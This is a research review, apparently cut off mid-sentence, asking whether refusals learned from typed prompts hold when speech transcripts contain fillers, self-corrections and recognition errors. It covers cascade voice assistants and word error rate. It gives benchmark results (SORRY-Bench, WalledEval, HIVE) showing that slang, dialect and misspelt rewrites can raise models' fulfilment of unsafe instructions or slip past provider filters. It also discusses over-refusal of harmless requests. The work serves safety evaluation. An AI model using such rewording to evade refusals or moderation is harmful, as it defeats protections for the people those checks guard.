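# Do refusals learned from written prompts hold for speech transcripts with disfluencies and recognition errors?

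## How speech becomes a prompt and how models learn to refuse

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken requests. Many current assistants use a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to continue and answer text. In many of these assistants, a separate program called the recogniser turns the speech into text, and the language model receives only this text, which it treats much like a typed message. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a poisoning. They often add a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text or audio as safe or unsafe. The language model learns to refuse, and the classifier learns to label, mostly from written prompts.

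When people speak a request, they say "um", break off, repeat themselves and change their minds halfway through a sentence. Speech recognisers get words wrong and sometimes leave out punctuation and capitals. Transcript-style input is text with these features. It is still unclear whether a model that refuses a harmful request in tidy writing also refuses it in this form, and whether it starts to refuse harmless requests that it would otherwise have answered (over-refusal). Few experiments test this directly. Most of the evidence comes from related research on misspelling, dialect, misheard commands and the understanding of disfluent speech, and some of it measures something other than refusal.

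### From sound to prompt

A cascade is a voice assistant that chains a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The microphone signal usually goes first to a voice activity detector, a small model that detects speech. The recogniser then transcribes the words. The application puts the transcript where a typed message would go, alongside the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. The language model then writes a reply or calls a tool such as a calendar, and the synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

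OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design when each stage needs to be visible, because the application can then store the transcript and check it against policy before the language model responds. A moderation classifier at that point reads the same transcript as the language model, so a single recognition error can make both safeguards fail. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues, notes that intermediate text makes errors easier to locate. But an error at one stage carries over to the next, and the transcript loses the intonation and stress of speech.

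The main alternative is an audio-language model, which processes the sound directly and produces no transcript for a separate model. There are also hybrids, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. It handles the conversation but passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which can be a developer's existing text workflow.

In a cascade, the form of the text depends on how the recogniser treats disfluencies, the breaks in fluent speech. One example is the self-correction in "how do i pick the lock on my own uh i mean my neighbours door". Linguists divide such a correction into parts, using a scheme that Shriberg introduced in 1994 and that *LARD* (2022), a method for generating artificial disfluencies, adopts. The abandoned words, "my own", are the reparandum. After the point of interruption comes an optional filler or editing phrase, the interregnum,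 here "uh i mean". The repair, "my neighbours", then replaces the abandoned words. Removing the reparandum and the interregnum leaves a fluent sentence. Many disfluencies are simpler, just a filler or a repeated word. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark of disfluent speech, also counts silent pauses, though these leave no words in a transcript.

A verbatim transcript keeps all fifteen words of the example. Human transcribers often do this deliberately. For example, the rules in *VAANI* (2026), a project on the languages of India, require transcribers to keep fillers, stutters, false starts and corrections such as "I was in my office, no sorry, home".

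Many recognisers leave out disfluencies without being told to. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that an open recogniser from the Qwen family transcribed 704 of 3,072 instances of "uh" and "um" (22.9%) in recordings of one speaker reading conversational transcripts aloud, and 201 of 3,067 (6.6%) in spontaneous speech from meetings. Output can also differ between versions of the same product. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on a clip of a person who stutters repeating the first sound of "just". Version 2 produced "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", while version 3 produced "so just". Whisper has no setting for keeping or dropping fillers. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), an opening prompt can make it keep more of them, but often makes it add words that nobody said.

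Other recognisers let users choose whether to keep disfluencies. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictated messages to eleven recognisers and found that Google's and ElevenLabs' wrote every word as spoken by default, but each had a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser with a single flag that removes fillers and repetitions, keeps only the speaker's final correction and adds standard punctuation. With the flag on, readability rose from 2.53 to 3.44 on the developers' internal five-point scale, while faithfulness fell from 3.51 to 3.44.

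Dictation tools can also rewrite what the speaker says. Rambler, a feature of Google's Android keyboard, turns the important parts of someone's speech into a concise message, according to Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*. Its recogniser resolves corrections such as "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday", according to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*. Apple's more conservative dictation in iOS 27 removes fillers but keeps a word that the speaker says twice in a row, according to BGR's *One Of The Best Features Of The Google Pixel 11*.

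These different kinds of transcript probably don't all affect refusals in the same way. A verbatim transcript of the lock-picking question mentions both the speaker's own door and a neighbour's door in one sentence. If a recogniser keeps only the corrected wording, the result is "how do i pick the lock on my neighbours door", which resembles a typed safety prompt and is probably easier to refuse. If it keeps the wrong wording, the question is about the speaker's own door. A rewriting tool may also drop details that the language model needs.

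### What word error rate counts

Studies of speech recognition usually summarise accuracy in one number, the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a reference text, using the fewest possible edits, and counts them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference, normally the words actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't increase N.

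Let the reference be the ten words "how do i pick the lock on my neighbours door".

| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how do i pick the log on my neighbours door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | something about a log; the harm is gone |
| how do um i pick the uh lock on my neighbours door | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20% | the same as before |
| how do i pick the lock | 0 | 4 | 0 | 40% | lock picking in general |

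A transcript's error rate does not show whether a model should still refuse the request. The transcript with the lowest error rate no longer contains a harmful request. The one with two fillers has twice that error rate, but the model should refuse it just as it should refuse the original. For the third transcript, the right response depends on the developer's policy, because hobbyists and people without their keys also ask that question.

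One problem is that the error-rate formula gives every word the same weight, while the harm in a request often depends on one or two words, such as the name of a drug. For names in general, Mansoor and colleagues report that Deepgram's recogniser wrote 81.4% of name words correctly in their English messages, compared with 91.1% of other words. This gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate because names made up just 183 of the 10,776 words.

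A transcript's error rate also depends on whether it is scored against the words spoken or the words intended. A verbatim transcript of the fifteen-word question with the self-correction has no errors against the speech, but a 50% error rate against the ten words the speaker meant, because it contains five extra words. A cleaned transcript has no errors against the intended words, but a 33% error rate against the speech, because it omits five of the fifteen words. Mansoor and colleagues scored their recordings both ways. In a quiet room, Google's recogniser had an error rate of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the speech. With its clean-up setting on, the rates were 3.9% and 4.6%. The test used one speaker who read prepared messages aloud, and the two rates would presumably differ more for someone composing a request while talking.

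Word error rates can miss fillers and formatting errors, depending on how transcripts are scored. Many evaluations strip capitals and punctuation before comparing texts. Whisper's text normaliser also deletes fillers, so the "um" and "uh" transcript in the table would score 0%. When Mansoor and colleagues counted wrong capitals and punctuation marks as errors, the rates on quiet English rose from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%. A safety study that reports a low word error rate may therefore have given its language model text with fillers and formatting errors.

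Recognisers with similar average error rates can also fail in different ways. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on quiet English in the dictation tests, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference was missing words. Two recognisers from AssemblyAI cut off the last three or more words in 4 of 16 whispered recordings, which leaves no visible gap in the transcript. The third row of the table shows what such a cut would do to the example. Software that processes the audio before the recogniser can also cause errors. When the team ran Whisper behind a voice activity detector that discarded supposed silence, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Results on ordinary speech may not carry over to unsafe speech, because error rates can differ between the two.

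### How developers train refusals

A language model learns to refuse late in training. During pretraining it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and at that stage it will follow a question about lock picking with whatever text plausibly comes next. Developers then train it on example prompts paired with the replies a good assistant would give, which for harmful prompts are refusals. In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people or another model pick the better ones, and an optimisation procedure makes similar answers more likely. This stage rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts and for helping with harmless ones, because an assistant that refused everything would be useless.

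The model has to learn from these examples what the harmful prompts have in common, which includes their meaning. But if nearly all of them are typed questions with correct spelling, then certain phrases and the general look of a well-formed written question also correlate with refusal. Training does not by itself force the model to ignore these cues, so the written origin of the prompts might matter.

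If refusals depend partly on surface wording, they should weaken on transcripts, which alter that wording, even where the model still understands the request. Alexander Wei and co-authors hypothesized more generally in 2023 that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model can understand and answer kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse.

The rival expectation is that a refusal depends on the meaning the model extracts from a request. Pretraining text includes forum posts without punctuation, chat logs, subtitles and machine-made captions, so a model trained on it should extract the same meaning with or without an "um" in the middle of the request. If refusals depend on that meaning, they should carry over to transcripts without special training. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may have a further advantage, since they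 can first restate a garbled request in plain words.

The two expectations agree when a disfluency leaves the keywords intact. Even a crude refusal based on keywords would survive an "um" at the start of a sentence. The expectations differ when the recogniser gets the keyword wrong but the context makes it clear. In "how do i pick the log on my neighbours door so i can get in without a key", most readers will understand that "log" should be "lock". A refusal tied to the wording might fail there, while one tied to the meaning should hold.

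They also differ when a recognition error puts an alarming word into harmless speech. Sridhar and Wu list a clip in which someone says "I am aircraft hummin" and Whisper transcribes it as "aircraft handguns". A model that reacts to single words is more likely to refuse such a transcript.

Neither expectation offers much assurance when the model fails to understand the text at all. *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (2025) reports that cascades did well on clean speech but lost more performance than directly trained speech models on disfluent prompts and human recordings. It attributes this to recognition errors, the removal of hesitations, punctuation choices and the missing tone of voice. The result concerns general performance, not refusals, but it means that a drop in refusals on transcripts could also come from poor comprehension. If the same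 model also answers ordinary questions worse on equally damaged text, it may not have understood what the speaker wanted. A drop in refusals while ordinary answers stay good would be much stronger evidence for the surface-wording view.

### Telling a failed refusal from a changed request

An alteration is meaning-preserving if a reader can still recover the original request from the text, and meaning-changing if the text now expresses a different request. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports a test in background noise where Whisper transcribed the command "Heat down" as "Feet down" and passed that to the language model. Whisper can also invent text. In the three-second clips that Sridhar and Wu examined, version 2 did this for 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. Version 3 reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0.9%.

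In *What the Filler?*, Wepner, Eckert and colleagues presented 46 disfluent utterances in Austrian German, with and without the filler, to nine recognition systems and 54 human listeners. The filler made no overall difference to whether the other words were recognised correctly, but broken-off syntax did. Among words with at least one correctly transcribed neighbour, about 5.0% were wrong in utterances where the speaker paused or broke off in the middle of a structure, against 3.3% where the structure was already complete. Errors also clustered, and 45.6% of words next to a mistranscribed word were themselves wrong.

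The sample is small and the setting narrow, but the finding suggests that tests should not treat written prompts with "um" added as realistic transcripts, because these prompts contain disfluencies but no recognition errors.

A hypothetical example shows why a study has to separate transcription changes that preserve a request's meaning from those that alter it. Suppose that testers speak 200 harmful requests to a cascade. Transcription preserves the meaning of 180, and the model complies with 9 of them. The recogniser changes the meaning of the other 20, and the model complies with 15, of which 12 have become harmless.

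| Invented example | Requests | Served | Served and still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | 180 | 9 | 9 |
| Meaning changed | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 24 | 12 |

The true rate of failed refusals is 12 in 200, or 6%. A tester who counted every answered request as a failed refusal would get 24 in 200, or 12%, because half of those answers were replies to harmless text. The five refusals among the changed requests are also ambiguous. Where the text had become harmless, they are over-refusals, but a tester using an ordinary refusal rate would count them as successes.

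Even the 6% does not show that transcripts weaken refusals, because the model may also comply with some of these requests when they are cleanly written. If it had also complied with 6 of the 9 intact requests in typed form, the transcript could account for only three new failures among 180. A sound test therefore compares the model's responses to clean and altered forms of each request, under the same instructions and settings, and examines the pairs in which its decision flips in either direction. Each form needs several runs because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

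The comparison also has to include the recogniser's transcript, which may contain errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that earlier research on understanding left this transcript out and compared a model's performance on audio with its performance on the original text. A safety study that plays speech to an audio-language model and types the same prompts to a text model has the same gap, so it does not test how a cascade responds to a misheard word.

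Testers can create altered versions by editing the text by hand, which lets them control what changes, or by a synthetic round trip, in which the written request is converted to synthetic speech and a recogniser transcribes it. OpenAI advises developers to start with synthetic speech for controlled single requests and then move on to human recordings. That order makes sense here too. A synthetic voice reading a clean prompt adds no hesitations or self-corrections, so a plain round trip produces recognition errors with few or no disfluencies. Inserting "um" into written text does the reverse, adding disfluencies without recognition errors.

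Someone then has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* has usable criteria, written for a test of translating Chinese dialect speech into Mandarin. An output fails if it gets a name wrong or if it changes or omits key information, such as a participant, an action, an object, a quantity or a negation. Differences in wording or punctuation are acceptable if the core meaning is the same. Under these criteria, a transcript with "log" in place of "lock" fails, but one that only adds two fillers passes.

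The rule is a little too strict for refusals because it compares the output with a reference text. An alert reader may well guess that "log" should be "lock" in "pick the log on my neighbours door". The language model receives only the transcript, so a reader who has not seen the original is the better judge of what the text still conveys.

The Qwen team had a language model apply the team's criteria and found that it agreed with human annotators in 95.35% of cases. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about nine labels in 200, which is as many as the intact requests that the tested model answered in the invented count. When failures are this rare, people should read at least every transcript that led to an answer.

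Testing only harmful requests would be misleading, because a model that refused every prompt containing "um" would get a perfect score. The test also needs harmless requests with the same alterations, such as "how do um i change the uh lock on my front door", to check whether the model still helps. Replies that ask the speaker to repeat the question should be counted separately, because they withhold help from a harmful request but also occur when the model has not understood the text.

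## Refusals under misspelling, slang and dialect: SORRY-Bench

Misspellings, slang and dialect change the wording of a request but usually keep its meaning, and transcription errors often do the same. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests refusals partly with such changes. It has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories that range from death threats and burglary to legal advice. The team also rewrote each instruction in 20 ways, adding 8,800 prompts. Each rewritten prompt can be compared with its cleanly written original, which a test of transcripts also needs, but the benchmark contains no speech or speech recogniser output.

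### How the team rewrote the prompts

SORRY-Bench's original instructions are deliberately uniform, each written or edited as a grammatical command with a clear unsafe aim. Six of the 20 rewrites change the writing style by turning the command into a question or putting it into slang, an uncommon dialect, misspelt text, technical terms or a role-play. The other 14 use persuasion, ciphers or translation. GPT-4 produced the six style rewrites by paraphrasing all 440 instructions, guided by a few worked examples. The dialect is therefore a language model's imitation, and the misspellings are deliberate.

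Misspellings are the closest match to recognition errors, because both replace the letters of a familiar word with the wrong ones. But a typing error often leaves a non-word such as "lokc", which is easy to recognise as "lock", while a speech recogniser usually substitutes a real word such as "log", which gives less of a clue. Slang and dialect use vocabulary and grammar that are more common in speech than in writing, and an accurate recogniser would keep them in the transcript. The question form is also relevant, since people often phrase requests to an assistant as questions. None of the 20 rewrites is designed to add fillers, false starts or self-corrections, or to remove punctuation. The benchmark can therefore show whether models still refuse unusually worded requests, but it provides little evidence about disfluency.

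The team reports a fulfilment rate, the share of unsafe instructions for which a model gives substantial, helpful content. To score replies automatically, the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on 2,640 replies that they had labelled by hand. On the remaining labelled replies, this judge correctly classified 93.4% of the fulfilments and 91.1% of the refusals. Its errors inflate low rates. If a model really fulfilled 10% of the instructions, the measured rate would be about 17%, because the judge would also misclassify 8.9% of the many refusals as fulfilments. Differences between styles should be less distorted, as long as the judge errs equally often on each style.

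The judge compares each reply with the original instruction, not the rewritten one, and counts any reply that doesn't fulfil it as a refusal. This includes nonsense, and cases where a model misreads a slang prompt and answers some other question. In the invented cascade test above, this corresponds to counting as fulfilled only the requests that the model served and that were still harmful.

### Eight models in 2024

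Xie and colleagues ran the rewritten prompts on eight models. Newer versions have since replaced all eight models, so the figures are historical. The first column gives the percentage of original prompts that each model fulfilled, and the other columns give the change in percentage points when the prompts were rewritten.

| Model | Original | Misspelt | Slang | Dialect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
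| GPT-4o | 30 | +5 | +12 | +14 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 0 | +3 | +6 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +8 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +1 | +9 | +10 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +12 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +2 | −11 | 0 | −13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +1 | 0 | +12 | −11 |

Misspelling raised the rate by 3.4 points on average, but nearly all of the increase came from Gemma, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The other five models' rates changed by two points or less. That is too little to interpret, because the rates of six of the models shifted by one to five points when the team re-ran the original prompts without random sampling.

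Slang and dialect made more difference, though not in a consistent direction. GPT-4o and both Llama models became more compliant in both styles, but Mistral's fulfilment rate fell 11 points on the slang prompts. A model that already fulfils two thirds of unsafe instructions has few refusals left to remove, so a rewrite that confuses it can easily lower its rate.

Six of the eight models refused questions more often than commands, though by only one point in three of them. The larger differences, in Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, are very unlikely to come from confusion, since a question is no harder to read than a command. Scoring may partly explain them. A model asked "can you write a threatening letter?" may discuss threatening letters without writing one, and the judge, which is given the original command, would not count that as help.

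### The November 2026 audit

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation on 17 model configurations in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, with one reply per prompt and the benchmark's own fine-tuned judge. They used the March 2025 release of the prompts. According to the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), that release leaves out the earlier impersonation category because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied.

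The table gives fulfilment rates in percent for the main models. A dash marks an average that the audit's tables do not give.

| Model | Original | Mean of six writing styles | Mean of all 20 styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 26.1 (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 57.6 (persuasion) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 58.5 (persuasion) |
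| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 91.5 (persuasion) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 94.3 (persuasion) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 94.4 (persuasion) |
| VibeThinker 3B | 38.5 | – | 29.0 | 58.8 (persuasion) |
| VibeThinker 3B after extra safety training | 19.0 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 23.4 (slang) |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 83.6 | – | 55.9 | 91.0 (persuasion) |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 58.4 | 98.0 (persuasion) |

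GPT-5.5's average fulfillment rate over all 20 styles is lower than its rate on the original prompts, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the average includes ciphers and translations, which GPT-5.5 fulfilled only 4.7% and 9.8% of the time. The six writing styles are more relevant to transcripts. Their mean fulfillment rate is higher than the original rate by 2.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.7 for Sonnet 5 and 0.4 for Opus 4.8. For the small open models with both figures, except the one with extra safety training, it is higher by about 5 to 11 points.

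Even these rises probably overstate the effect of transcript-like wording. The six styles include technical terms and role-play, which have no real counterpart in recognition errors. In the 2024 results, those two accounted for about four fifths of the average rise across the writing styles.

Latif and colleagues give no separate figure for misspellings. For GPT-5.5, the six styles average 19.3% and slang alone is 26.1%, so the other five average 17.9%, less than one point above the original prompts. The misspelling figure may be above or below that average, but it cannot exceed 26.1%, because slang was the worst style. Misspelling could have had a large effect only if the other four styles made the model noticeably stricter.

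### Testing the slang result

The nine-point rise under slang is the audit's clearest sign that informal wording can weaken the refusals of a fairly recent commercial model. But the table includes slang because it had the worst result of 20 styles. Even if all 20 had the same true rate, the measured rates would vary, and the highest would be above the true rate.

The size of this bias depends on the sampling error. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is

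SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 440 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points at 17.0% and 2.1 points at 26.1%. The highest of 20 independent measurements of the same quantity is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors too high. So if no style had any effect on GPT-5.5, the worst one would still look about 3.3 points worse than it is, which is well short of the nine-point difference.

A formal test leads to a similar conclusion. If the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 2.1²), or about 2.8 points. The nine-point difference is 3.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, in either direction, about once in a thousand comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious way to allow for many comparisons, multiplies this probability by the number of comparisons. For 20 styles the result is about 0.02, below the usual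 threshold of 0.05. The slang effect is therefore still statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain, with a corrected 95% interval from just under 1 point to about 17. A paired test on the same 440 requests would probably narrow the interval.

GPT-5.5 stands out among the audit's 17 configurations partly because slang happened to be its worst style. A stricter correction, for all 340 combinations of model and style, raises the p-value to about 0.4, so the effect is no longer statistically significant. However, GPT-4o had already fulfilled 12 points more of the slang prompts in 2024, and seeing the same direction of change in two OpenAI models on the same benchmark makes a fluke less likely.

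The extra safety training in the table is a case where the correction matters more. VibeThinker 3B fulfilled 19.0% of the original prompts after that training and 23.4% in slang, again its worst style. That gap of 4.4 points is only 1.6 standard errors, about what picking the highest of 20 would produce by itself. (Latif and colleagues list the rise as 5.7 points and point out that the figures do not match.)

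Seven of the 32 changes in the 2024 table pass the same rough test after correction for 32 comparisons. Four are rises, for GPT-4o in slang and in dialect, OpenChat in dialect, and Gemma with misspellings. Three are falls, for Mistral in slang and for Mistral and OpenChat with questions. Gemma is the only one of the eight models with a misspelling effect that clearly exceeds sampling error.

The slang effect is statistically significant, but that does not establish that slang weakened the model's own refusals. On the original prompts, GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 54 of 440 cases and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37, and neither kind of reply can count as fulfilment. GPT-5.5 fulfilled about 40 more prompts when they were written in slang. That whole increase could come from the provider's filter missing slang, or from fewer blank replies. A filter that misses slang would still be a safety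 failure, but in screening rather than in the model's refusals.

Latif and colleagues also warn that the original and rewritten prompts may not have run under matching settings. And the original prompts have been public for some time. A model trained on them may refuse the original wording more reliably than a rewrite, and that difference would look like a weakness to slang.

It also matters which requests the model fulfilled. The benchmark includes requests that many developers allow, such as drafting a lease for one's own house, and the 2024 models fulfilled legal, religious and ethical requests 74–80% of the time on average. The audit also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge GPT-5.5's replies to the original prompts using a different rubric. It marked only 3.4% of them as unsafe, while the benchmark's judge counted 17.0% as fulfilling the request. A nine-point rise in fulfilled requests might therefore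 consist mostly of advice that not everyone would consider unsafe.

The audit has no separate figure for dialect either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that prompts in African American English and Singaporean English reduced refusals to near zero, whereas explicitly stating an identity, such as "I am Black", raised the odds of refusal by 400%. The researchers call the drop in refusals a jailbreak. However, they compared the replies with Wikipedia text, which suggests that many prompts were ordinary questions on subjects such as politics and religion. Fewer refusals of such questions may just mean less over-refusal.

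### When a low rate means that the model did not understand

A lower fulfilment rate may not mean a model is safer, because Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal whether the model declined or failed to understand the prompt. Mistral 7B fulfilled 67% of the unsafe instructions in English but only 9% when they were translated into Malayalam. The team attributes the drop to the model's weakness in languages with little training text, so it is unlikely to reflect greater caution. Gemma 7B, which handles such languages better, went from 18% in English to 73% in Malayalam.

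Unusual wording can therefore raise the fulfilment rate by making a model less likely to recognise a harmful request, and at the same time lower it by making the model less likely to understand the request at all. Suppose a model understands 95% of clean prompts and complies with 20% of those, so it fulfils 19% overall. In heavy slang, it understands only 70% but complies with 27% of those, so it still fulfils about 19%. Its benchmark score would barely change, even though it had become about a third more likely to comply with the harmful requests it understood.

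Models do partly misunderstand slang. In *Far Out* (2026), native speakers reviewed 120 of the worst errors an OLMo model made when filling in Australian and Indian slang expressions. Most were partial misunderstandings. The model often caught the sense and tone but missed the local expression, and it sometimes took slang literally. If Mistral misunderstood slang in the same way in 2024, that could account for some of its 11-point drop.

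The same difficulty arises in research on African languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of the Yoruba prompts but a good share of the English ones. Yet measured harm in Yoruba was often low, because the models understood the language poorly. Models that refused more tended to do less harm, but this correlation was weaker in Yoruba (−0.41) than in English (−0.84) or Nigerian Pidgin (−0.97). *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise concludes that weak language skills can make a model's ability to refuse look better than it is.

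An unchanged or lower fulfilment rate on transcripts would therefore be poor evidence that refusals held. This is another reason to test harmless requests in the same wording.

### Rewriting harmful and harmless prompts

Gupta, Yau and colleagues (2024), in *WalledEval*, a toolkit for safety tests, come closer to covering both harmful and harmless requests. They rewrote 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark in nine ways, which gave 1,800 new prompts. The rewrites include misspelling sensitive words, inserting meaningless characters, paraphrasing, changing the tense and translating into Chinese. They also made 3,600 new prompts from the 450 in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

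18 of 20 models gave a smaller share of safe replies to the rewritten HarmBench prompts than to the originals. Most of the drops were modest. ChatGPT-4 fell from 97.5% to 95.9% and Claude 3 Sonnet from 100% to 99.3%, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from 97.0% to 88.7%. Two Mistral models rose by about 12 points. On XSTest, 17 of the 20 models made less accurate decisions about which requests to answer, and the average score fell by about seven points.

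These figures pool all the rewrites, so they do not isolate the effect of misspelling. The XSTest scores also do not separate harmless requests that a model wrongly refused from unsafe ones that it wrongly accepted. Some rewrites changed the meaning of the prompts. One turned the Python question into "How can I kibosh a Pythoneer's process?", and Gupta and colleagues dropped one kind of rewrite from XSTest because it did not preserve the prompts' meaning.

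Another weakness of the XSTest scores is that the models never had to answer the requests, only choose between "I refuse to answer this question" and "I can answer this question". Llama 2 7B chose correctly on 9.8% of the original prompts, when guessing would have given about 50%, so it seems to have been unable to handle the format itself. To isolate the effect of misspelling, a tester would have to apply only the misspelling rewrite, test the harmless and unsafe prompts separately, and read the models' replies.

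## Which features of a transcript impair understanding: the HIVE experiments

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may fail to help with it without refusing. To interpret refusals on transcripts, testers therefore need to know which features of a transcript make a request hard to understand. Hu, Segura and colleagues studied this in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (August 2026) using HIVE, a program that rewrites a typed question as someone might say or mistype it. They measured correct answers, not refusals, on ordinary tests of arithmetic, programming and knowledge, so anything the results suggest about harmful requests is an inference.

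### Seventeen alterations of the same question

HIVE alters questions in 17 ways. Six imitate typing errors and eleven imitate speech or its transcription. For casual speech, a language model (Qwen2.5 7B) rewrites the question with fillers, false starts and self-corrections, as in a podcast. For prepared speech, it imitates a lecture with few hesitations. Three more alterations imitate dictation tools by having a language model tidy up the casual version. One of these compresses it into a textbook question. The other two tighten the wording but keep the order, and differ only in the model that does the rewriting. Another alteration deletes the fillers from the casual version. The last five each change one feature of the written question, for instance by adding fillers or removing capitals and punctuation. HIVE also has two controls, one that puts the question before the facts and one that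 shuffles the answer options.

The team tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4) on six benchmarks. Three contain arithmetic word problems, one contains Python programming tasks and two are multiple-choice. Up to 200 questions per benchmark and five random seeds produced 550,000 scored answers. The team compared each one with the same model's answer to the unaltered question.

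One of the arithmetic problems asks how many sheets of paper Miguel uses in a month if he uses two 30-sheet pads a week. The table shows part of the problem in each form, with the change in accuracy across all six benchmarks. The last column leaves out questions that a language model judged to have changed in meaning.

| Alteration | Excerpt | Change in accuracy | Same, meaning unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
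| None | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week. | – | – |
| Casual speech | um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know, every week | −7.4% | −7.0% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | so, if Miguel, uses two pads of paper, every week | −7.6% | −6.7% |
| Prepared speech | So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week. | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Tightening rewrite (two versions) | If Miguel uses two pads of paper every week | −7.0%, −8.1% | −5.5%, −6.4% |
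| Compressing rewrite | if he uses 2 pads of 30 sheets per week? | −24.1% | −14.9% |
| Fillers added to the written question | Um, Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper a week. | −4.4% | −4.3% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week | −2.7% | −2.7% |
| Numbers written as words | Miguel uses two pads of paper a week. | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Homophones | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a weak. | −0.4% | −0.4% |
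| Some small words dropped | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper week. | −0.2% | −0.2% |

These changes are relative, not percentage points. If a model's accuracy on benchmark b is a_b on clean questions and a′_b on altered ones, the overall change is the geometric mean of the six ratios, minus one:

change = (a′₁/a₁ × a′₂/a₂ × … × a′₆/a₆)^(1/6) − 1

On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, for example, casual speech lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 66.1%, a relative drop of 7.9%.

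Losing capitals and punctuation lowers benchmark results only slightly. An appendix puts the loss at 1.0 percentage points, which is smaller than the figure in the main table. Different units explain only part of the difference, because the six benchmark results in the main table average a loss of 1.8 points.

The team mainly compares an average loss of 9.7% for speech with 3.0% for typing errors. But the speech average covers only six of the eleven speech alterations, and four of those six are attempts to clean up the casual version. The average loss for casual and prepared speech alone is about 5.8%.

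### Why deleting the fillers did not help

Fillers alone lower accuracy, but casual speech lowers it about as much without them as with them. When Hu and colleagues added fillers to written questions, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. With casual speech, accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with the clean questions. After they deleted the fillers, it was 4.8 points lower, a difference well within chance. So some other feature of casual speech must be enough to cause the loss by itself.

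The 2.6-point drop probably overstates the effect of fillers in real transcripts. The team added about nine fillers to each question, and the questions averaged 41 words. Many recognisers leave most fillers out, and the one Kim tested kept fewer than a quarter. The effect also varied by model. Added fillers lowered Llama's accuracy about as much as casual speech did but barely affected Phi-4.

The other feature seems to be sentence structure. The clean questions averaged 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas. The casual versions averaged 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas, because the rewriting model had strung the facts together in one long sentence. Deleting the fillers removed about half of the commas but left the facts strung together. Prepared speech, which kept its full stops, did roughly half as much damage. Missing punctuation alone can't explain the damage, since removing it from well-formed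 sentences did little harm.

To see what went wrong, the team examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama solved in clean form but not in casual speech, and that the judge considered unchanged. In 11 of them, Llama had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. One problem stated that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks and asked about two DVDs, already played 356 and 135 times. Given the clean text, Llama applied the limit to each disc:

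(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

Given the casual version, it applied a single limit to the pair:

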